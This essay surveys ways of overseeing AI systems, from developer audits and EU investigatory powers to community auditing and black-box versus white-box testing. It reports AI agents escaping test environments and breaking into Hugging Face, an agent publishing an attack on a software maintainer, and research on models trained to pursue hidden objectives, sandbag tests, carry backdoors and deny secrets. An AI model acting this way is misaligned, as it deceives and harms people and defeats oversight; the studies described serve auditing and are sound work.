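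A claim about monitoring is relatively easy to audit because people can check it against code and logs. A claim that a model will never deceive its users is harder to check, because the model is opaque to auditors too. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about anything beyond the particular settings of the test. Full access lets an auditor overcome secrecy, but she is still limited by the available methods for understanding models.

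### How auditors protect secrets

Companies worry that auditors will leak valuable information or pass it to rivals. The simplest precaution is to keep the information on the company's premises. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort and used company devices that never left the site. A company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it, and require confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks.

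Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a protected part of a computer chip, so that the company can't see the auditor's tests and the auditor can't copy the model. So far this has worked only on small models that aren't in commercial use. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but it still takes too much computing power to use on a large scale.

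Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that saw them could train its model to pass the tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at the tests, keep them or train on them without permission.

After the audit, the company's board would receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator would too. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. The OpenAI pilot followed part of this plan. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers weren't allowed to reveal what it had removed.

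Under terms like these, a company could hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers more protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions if a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

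### Why findings should expire

An update can make an audit or an operator's own tests misleading within days. An auditor might confirm in March that a monitor catches most attacks. If in April the company raises the alert threshold or launches a product without the monitor, the March finding no longer describes what customers use.

Each finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed significantly, the finding would be invalid until an auditor rechecked it. Brundage and colleagues would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour for changes.

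There is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system must be to invalidate an audit finding. If every small update invalidated findings, no developer would hold a valid audit for long. But a company could remove a safeguard and keep its certificate if only a new model required a new audit.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

A private auditor can't enter a company without its permission. The European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, under Article 92 of the AI Act. Its AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't give enough information to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's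 usual interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the same maximum as the Act sets for operators.

Before August, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill for access. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

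The Commission first used its new powers to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

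OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or even recall a model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely on the companies' word.

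On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but her officials still lacked an overview and had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She described investigations only as a possible next step, so the Commission had apparently not yet used Article 92 to evaluate a model.

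If Virkkunen is right, written questions can't reveal everything, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. This is a good reason for the Commission to examine the systems itself. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They would leave most audits to private organisations, with a public body to set standards and withdraw the licences of bad auditors. The two approaches could be combined, since the Commission can appoint outside experts and has the legal power that private auditors lack.

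### The operators that audits would miss

Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers of closed models. They leave out companies that only use other people's models, and much of their plan doesn't apply to open-weight models. Article 92 likewise covers models, not how a particular business uses them. But an operator can do a lot of harm with a well-made model. The welfare agency in the earlier example could buy an audited model and still set the fraud threshold so low that hundreds of honest people lose their payments. A careless operator might treat the audit as a reason to skip their own tests.

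Supporters can reply that it makes sense to audit developers first, because one improvement to a model benefits everyone who uses it. If 10,000 businesses use the same model, a $1 million audit costs $100 per business. An assessment of a business that uses the model also can't be fully credible if nobody has examined the model.

Governments could extend the effect of audits by refusing to buy a model for health care or defence unless its developer has passed an audit at a stated level. The contract could also set conditions on the agency's use of the model, such as keeping logs and publishing an error profile. This would work best where one part of government supervises another. In Robodebt, the department was the careless operator, so it would have had to impose the conditions on itself.

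Insurance could encourage private businesses to use audited models. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI because they can't estimate the risk. Audits would give them better information, and they could offer lower premiums to businesses that choose audited models. Brundage expects insurers to be particularly important in pushing companies towards audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Before that can happen, many businesses need to know whether their policies cover AI, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle the question. An insurer would also have to ask how the business uses the model, since an audited model with too many permissions can still delete a customer's records.

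The most direct reply is to audit operators too. Brundage and colleagues accept that their proposal needs separate checks on how organisations use AI in particular settings. In the earlier numerical example, care cost the operator $100,000. Even an AAL-1 audit costs at least three times that, so small businesses would need something much cheaper. An auditor could examine an operator's permissions, approval steps, logs and error rates without access to the model's weights.

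The AI Act will provide only part of this. It requires AI systems for uses such as lending and social benefits to pass an assessment before sale, but lets developers carry out the assessment themselves for most of these uses. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) incorrectly says that the assessment must be external. Because the assessment takes place before sale, it also can't show how a particular operator will run the system.

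These measures would have had little effect on the person behind MJ Rathbun, who apparently ran the agent as a private experiment and so had no public contract to lose and little reason to buy insurance. Audits of the model providers might have helped a little if they had checked how the providers handle complaints from people like Shambaugh. But the agent's work was split between providers, so each provider's monitoring could have worked as claimed and still missed what the agent was doing.

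## The view that affected people and the public should do the watching

Scott Shambaugh himself noticed MJ Rathbun's attack on him, which audits of the model providers might well have missed. Supporters of community oversight want to rely more on people like him, who deal with AI systems in daily life, and on the journalists, volunteers and local bodies who can help them.

Experts tend to find the faults they think to look for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Anyone who worshipped at one of those mosques would have seen the mistake at once. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*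 (2022) cites behavioural studies of why users so often find harms that expert-led audits miss.

Together, users also see far more of a system than an auditor does. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while a million people who each use the system once will encounter it about ten times. Those ten people still have to recognise the fault and report it.

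Affected people also owe the operator nothing. An auditor may soften her criticism because she hopes the company will hire her again, but an angry customer has no such reason to hold back. A benefit claimant is less free to criticize, because she needs the agency's money and may fear that complaining will cause her trouble.

### Accountability to the public and through auditors

In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) agree with the public administration scholar Bovens that accountability requires both answers and possible consequences. They distinguish two ways to secure these. Under direct public accountability, citizens get the information themselves. Under indirect accountability, auditors have a legal right to ask for it, courts can punish an organisation that refuses, and citizens keep some control through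 the legislators who wrote the law.

Suppose a city's fraud model wrongly flags too many migrants. If the city has to publish its error rates, residents can complain, campaign or vote the mayor out. If only an auditor sees the rates, she can report the city to a regulator, but residents may learn only that the city failed an inspection.

Publicity has some practical advantages, though Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that each has limits. Fear of exposure may improve officials' behaviour, but the media take up only a few cases. Outsiders may spot mistakes, although a small group of experts may do so just as well. People can also decide whether to use a system, but a welfare claimant can't choose a different office.

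They think these doubts don't defeat another argument, that citizens of a democracy have a right to hold their government to account even if doing so doesn't improve its decisions. They imagine a company whose software secretly applies fairer principles than the officials asked for. Residents are better off, but they no longer govern themselves. However, Loi and Spielkamp accept that audits required by law can satisfy the same right, so the argument doesn't show that direct accountability is better. It also applies more clearly to governments than to private companies.

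Where people can't follow what an operator publishes, journalists and activists could translate for them, as an article from BI Norwegian Business School suggests.

### Users testing a system together

In September 2020 a white Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on a video call. Twitter's software, which cropped wide pictures to make previews, cut out the colleague. The user swapped their positions and got the same result.

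Other users joined in. One put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. The tester then swapped McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one, in case the color was affecting the crop, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it but had not found the problem. The company promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

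Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases where users detect and investigate harmful behaviour through their ordinary use of a system. Typically, somebody notices a problem and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. If the audit succeeds, the company fixes the problem or the press reports it.

The Twitter users' tests were good evidence of a problem but a poor measure of its size, because people mostly shared the striking results. When Twitter ran its own larger test in 2021, it found a 4 per cent difference in favour of white people over Black people. It also found an 8 per cent difference in favour of women over men, although some users had suspected that the software cropped women out.

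A weakly supported complaint can get more publicity than a well-supported one. Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's own forums and attracted a lot of attention, but their lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on Booking.com had stronger evidence. They found that a hotel still received 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark for everything, but the site offered them no way to talk to each other, and few outsiders noticed. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

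Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so their collection probably leaves out many attempts that got little attention. It therefore can't show how often everyday auditing works.

Some harms are easier for users to establish than others. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", one example was enough to show the harm. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney saw advertisements linking her name with an arrest record, she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically to show discrimination. A single refused loan is likewise little evidence of discrimination.

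### Legal protection for people who test AI systems

People who test an AI system may break its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked their credit cards and email addresses.

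Researchers also feared lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and copyright law lets them sue people who get around technical protections. Some AI companies had already promised not to sue security researchers, but these promises often didn't cover other tests, such as trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

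Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. For example, they would have to avoid other people's private data and keep any flaw they found confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, so that the company couldn't exclude its critics.

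A safe harbour depends on what people do, whatever they call themselves, so a malicious operator who posed as a researcher and stole data would lose the protection. Brundage and colleagues likewise reject blanket immunity and would require researchers to show, in a dispute, that they had followed the rules.

The policies that Longpre and colleagues examined date from early 2024. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that companies adopting it promise to take no legal action against researchers, to waive some terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another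 company's model, the model developer's promise may therefore not protect someone who tests the bank's chatbot.

A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution either. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none had a safe harbour for researchers who use AI to look for security flaws.

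### Reporting flaws and recording incidents

Someone who has found a flaw must also find out where to report it. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that security testers had standard procedures for reporting ordinary software flaws. For flaws in AI, he said, he just wrote a paper and put it online. A flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on that model, and he didn't know which companies to tell.

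*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and many researchers didn't know that some of the systems existed. There was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

They built a single form that can replace many of these. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Depending on the answers, up to 30 further questions follow, six of them compulsory. The person can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form instead directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing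 the evidence may be a crime.

The form will probably help researchers more than other affected people. Developers want to know which model and version had the flaw and how the person came across it, but someone whose loan application failed usually can't tell them. The form also doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

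Public databases record harm that has already happened. Anyone can submit a news report or other account to the AI Incident Database, where editors group reports about the same event. Its entry on MJ Rathbun, number 1373, includes one of The Shamblog's posts. A journalist or regulator can search the entries to see whether an apparent accident has happened before. Similar collections include one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the independent AIAAIC repository.

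These databases can't show how common a harm is, because they record only what people noticed and wrote about. An increase in entries may mean more harm or just more press coverage. Companies have information that would fill some of the gaps, but they have no general duty under American law to publish it. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a US company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has been harmed yet.

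### Public registers of government algorithms

People can't complain about a system if they don't know it exists. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of some of the algorithms they used. A typical entry gives the system's purpose, the data it uses, the role of staff in its decisions, and a contact address. A claimant can find out that a model helped select her for an investigation, and a journalist knows which documents to ask for.

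A register depends on officials to fill it in. The British government made entries compulsory for its ministries in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 records on the national register in January 2025. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems, though the entries for policing and migration will not be public.

Even a complete entry describes only what officials think a system does. It won't reveal a bias they haven't looked for. A careless department may not realise that software it bought contains a model.

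### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to decide which of them to investigate for possible fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over its development in 2018.

The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using a series of questions about them. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, ability in Dutch and the length of their last relationship. Some were caseworkers' impressions, such as whether a person seemed good at persuading others. The model had learned from the results of 12,707 earlier investigations and gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1.

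Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit that organises cross-border investigations, requested the model under freedom-of-information law and eventually obtained both the model and its training data, which is much more than most outsiders ever see. They could change one detail about an invented claimant and see how the score changed. In March 2023, they and the magazine WIRED reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Specialists who looked at the city's performance figures thought the model was not much better than choosing people at random.

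The journalists showed that outsiders can test an opaque model thoroughly if they can run it as often as they like, but Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's court of audit, an official watchdog, warned that it might be biased. The journalists' main contribution was to show the public how the bias worked and give other cities a reason to check their own systems. They also depended on the city's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports had sent similar requests to authorities across Europe, and most refused to release anything comparable.

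### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. It used only 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, much as Rudin recommends. It also hired outside consultants to check for bias and consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates.

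MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the model in June 2025. It was trained on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In the first tests, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though its inputs did not include nationality. The developers greatly reduced the difference by giving some training cases more weight than others.

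The Participation Council still objected. Its members thought the city was wrong to be suspicious of people who asked for help, so they didn't want a fairer way of choosing suspects. A test for bias couldn't have answered this objection, and an auditor asked only whether the model treated groups equally would have had no reason to raise it.

The council could advise the city but not overrule it. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants.

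The disappointing results probably mattered more than the council's objection, since the city had gone ahead with the pilot despite that objection. Nobody knows whether the council would have stopped a model that worked. If the city wanted affected people to have real control, it would have to give them a veto, or at least require elected councillors to answer their objections before a vote.

### Rules made by volunteers and local councils

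Some communities can enforce their own rules. Matplotlib, the project that Shambaugh helps to run, requires any code to be submitted by a human who can show that they understand it. LLVM, a project that makes tools for programmers, expects people to read AI-generated code before submitting it and to answer questions about it. Reviewers can check whether a contributor understands the code by asking about it, and nobody has to understand the AI model.

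Volunteers can enforce such a rule because they decide what goes into their software. They can close a request or block an account without going to court. But their power doesn't extend beyond the project. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own website, where matplotlib's rules didn't apply. An operator can also pretend that no agent was involved.

Elected councils can stop the police from buying surveillance technology before it harms anyone. More than 20 American cities and counties have passed laws on police surveillance, many of them after the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, launched a campaign in 2016. Under a typical law, the police must publish a description of the technology, its cost, its likely effects and the rules for using it. The council then holds a public hearing and votes, and the police report each year on how they used the technology.

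Evaluations suggest that these laws produce more information but don't always restrain the police. Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's law in 2019 and found that officials sometimes didn't recognise that a listed technology used algorithms or machine learning. Residents who read the official description might therefore not have known to ask about the model's errors. New York's law requires the police to publish their policies but doesn't give the council a vote. In 2022 the city's inspector general found that many of these policies used general language and grouped several technologies together, making it hard to tell what each one did.

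A vote gives residents more power, but councillors can still overrule them. In 2023 San Diego's council approved streetlights with cameras and number-plate readers, although its volunteer privacy board had recommended against them. The police may also get around a ban. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that they had asked other forces to run searches for them at least five times. Also in 2024, the city's voters allowed the police to try new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

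Public pressure can still change a vote. In 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors approved a policy that let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme emergencies. The vote took place under a state law that requires such votes on military equipment. The board reversed its decision a week later, after protests. Because the law had made the proposal public, residents could respond before the police had used a robot in this way.

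### Access, loud voices and false accusations

Critics say that volunteers lack the access, time and legal protection to examine powerful organisations. Public registers and freedom-of-information laws would help volunteers get access to government systems, and safe harbours would help protect them from lawsuits. Time is harder to provide. The people most affected by a welfare model may have several jobs or be caring for children, and few can spend months analysing data. Governments could pay claimants to sit on advisory councils, and foundations could pay technical experts to help them. But whoever pays may gain some influence over what the claimants and experts examine.

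The groups that complain loudest may also not be those who suffer most. A complaint about race and Twitter's cropping software drew thousands of people, while an earlier complaint about gender drew only a handful. The two people who started the complaints had similar numbers of followers, and Shen and colleagues couldn't explain the difference in response. A benefit claimant with no followers may attract no attention, especially if she is ashamed of needing help.

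Councils like Amsterdam's are a partial answer because they invite affected people to speak, including those who are not good at getting attention. A city could also ask a random sample of the people its system flagged about their experience. This would reach claimants who would never join a council or start a campaign.

A crowd can also accuse the wrong person. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly suggested that a missing student was one of the bombers. He had already died, and his family faced the accusations while still searching for him. People are similarly tempted to guess who runs an anonymous AI agent, which is why Shambaugh kept his clues about MJ Rathbun's operator to himself.

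Testing a system is less dangerous than hunting for a person. If users wrongly accuse Twitter's software of preferring red ties, somebody can run another test, and no private person suffers. Communities can publish evidence about what a system did and give clues about its operator only to the website, the police or a court. The AI Incident Database takes some care of this kind by writing in its headline that MJ Rathbun "allegedly" published the attack. It is harder to ask a victim for this restraint when the website and the police do nothing, because naming a suspect may be her only way to apply pressure.

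## How much can outsiders learn without seeing inside?

The Twitter users who exposed the faulty cropping software had only black-box access. If this kind of testing finds most of the serious faults, volunteers, journalists and small auditing firms can do much of the oversight, and they need little from companies except an account and a promise not to sue. If it doesn't, oversight depends on companies granting more access, either by choice or because the law forces them to.

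### What queries can miss

Casper and colleagues think black-box testing is far from enough. They compare it to judging a computer program without being able to read or change its code. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which will be revealing. She could easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

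A larger sample of typical requests may not help. If a rare phrase triggers the failure, the model might fail every time someone uses it, and she would not discover this from thousands of ordinary requests.

Queries also reveal little about why a system gives the outputs it does. A lending model might approve men and women at the same rate and still treat individual applicants objectionably. Asking a language model to explain its answer isn't a reliable way to find out, because the explanation often differs from the process that produced the answer. An outsider who gets a harmless reply also can't tell whether the model itself produced it or a separate filter removed something harmful. That matters if an operator later runs the model without the filter.

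### What weights, further training and documents add

An auditor who has the weights can search for failures much more efficiently than by trying one input after another. She can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, then make them. This works very well for images. It is harder for text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways to approximate it. She can also alter the model's internal activity directly, to see whether some internal state would produce harmful behaviour, even if she hasn't found the words that lead to that state.

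Outsiders can sometimes gain this advantage indirectly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023, by working on an open model. They cite this to show how useful access to weights is, but it also suggests that outsiders can test a closed model better when a similar open one exists.

Querying a model can reveal a fault, but no number of queries can rule it out. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. Finding no sign of this in thousands of conversations would be somewhat reassuring. It would be more reassuring if a classifier that reads the model's internal activity couldn't distinguish the two groups, since the model can hardly tailor its answers to a difference it doesn't represent internally.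 The classifier might simply be poor, though, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but the abilities sometimes remain dormant. An auditor who can train the model a little further may find out whether an ability is dormant or gone. This is especially important for models with open weights and for closed models that customers can retrain.

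Documents help in more ordinary ways. Setting up a training experiment from scratch can take weeks or months, and using the developer's code saves most of that time. An auditor with access to internal test results can see what the developer has already checked and look elsewhere. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Records can also show whether a developer knew about a problem and what it did next, which a court may want to know.

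Casper and colleagues argue that a developer can offer much of this without handing over a copy of the model. An auditor could send her analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results, although nobody had yet worked out how to make this both flexible and secure. They doubt that companies will offer such access voluntarily. While lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. All publicly known outside audits of the leading models as of early 2024 had been black-box, with at most a few documents added. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still generally true of unreleased models in late 2025. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 go further.

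### Black-box access as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. Models that share training data, a training procedure or an architecture can still differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who studied only these could find warning signs but couldn't say what the finished model does. She needs to test the trained model, and black-box access is the weakest form of access that lets her do so. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every part as well.

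They therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, and they think it also has advantages. It exposes few trade secrets, so companies have less reason to refuse it. It lets an auditor test situations that haven't happened yet, even before the model is released. The same test works on models with quite different internals, so a regulator can standardise it and repeat it cheaply.

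AI systems are also easier to test this way than people are. To check a company's recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them, give them applications and hope they didn't behave better than usual. But she can send a hiring model as many invented applications as she likes.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. Such an audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Cen and Alur write requirements of this kind as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system. For a limit on the gap between two groups, g(f) = |selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B| − η, where η is the largest gap the rule allows. An auditor can calculate this without the system's weights. If the tool selects 30 per cent of one group and 22 per cent of the other, and the limit is 5 percentage points, then g(f)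 = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, and the tool fails.

The auditor has to estimate those rates from a sample, so it matters who loses when the evidence is limited. If the law presumes that a tool complies, the employer benefits from supplying as little data as possible, because the auditor then can't prove a violation. Under the opposite presumption, the employer has to produce enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. Cen and Alur point out that New York's law doesn't specify which presumption applies. A presumption against the employer could get the auditor information that would otherwise require a legal order, much like the presumption Cofone and Strandburg want when a system has a bad error profile.

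Cen and Alur accept that black-box testing can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not explain why a particular person got a particular result. They mention Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula might have questioned it years earlier.

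Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that some questions need more than black-box access, but they differ on when an auditor should get it. Cen and Alur would have auditors justify any deeper access, and they think full access is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues would use deeper access whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny, because a weak audit can make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

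### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can test these claims by training a fault into a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that graded it, instead of doing what those systems were supposed to reward, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found it.

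The contest showed that people can find a concealed objective. But with only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the contest.

AI investigators can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game with chat, tools for reading the model's internals and a search of its training data. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess, but when the researchers pooled findings from many copies, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. In one run, the agent saw signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Anthropic found that reading internals and searching the training data were key to winning, which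 supports Casper and colleagues' case for both white-box and outside-the-box access. But the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

Black-box testing has done better in later experiments. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it. One model's secret was a word, another's was a coded instruction that it followed, and the third's was the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Black-box techniques worked best in all three cases. Techniques that read the model's internals also helped, but less. The guessing model had an easier job than a real auditor would, because it was told what kind of secret to look for.

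AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours each time. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best black-box tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write varied opening passages, which the investigated model continued as plain text.

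White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate. On the models that had received the strongest training against confessing, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. In one version of a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, in 8 with a tool that lists active features inside the model, and in 15 with the best black-box tool.

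Some of this reflects the investigator's limitations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. In another case, the model being investigated cheated on programming tests, and the tool gave the agent a good clue by pointing to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert with the same clue might have done better.

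The public may not be able to match the success of the black-box tools, because the best tools in both experiments needed control over parts of the text that an ordinary chat application doesn't let users edit, such as the opening words of the model's own answer. Members of the public are closer to the agent that used only chat, which failed in nearly two thirds of its attempts. A small auditor may therefore need some cooperation from the developer even to do a good black-box audit.

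*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reported the most discouraging result for auditors. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, so that a dangerous model looks harmless. In the main game, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team had 160 working hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three remaining models because their harmless quirks looked suspicious.

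The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer brought out its full ability, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed earlier. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the team still misjudged three of the five. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do, but she needs permission to train the model.

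The team could examine the models' internals from the start, so this wasn't a clean comparison of black-box and white-box access. In an easier practice game, it had used only black-box methods, which mostly worked but missed one of two sandbaggers.

The value of deeper access may depend on the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answered medical questions. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it identify the racial bias, but one made it worse at identifying the age bias. With black-box access, the auditor did best when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). If the newest models reveal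 less in their reasoning, as OpenAI says of Astra, black-box auditors may lose one of their best sources of evidence.

The later experiments only partly confirm the early evidence for deeper access. Access to internals and training data can decide whether an audit succeeds, and training a model can reveal abilities that other methods miss. But auditors with white-box tools don't consistently do better than auditors with good black-box tools, and both miss some faults.

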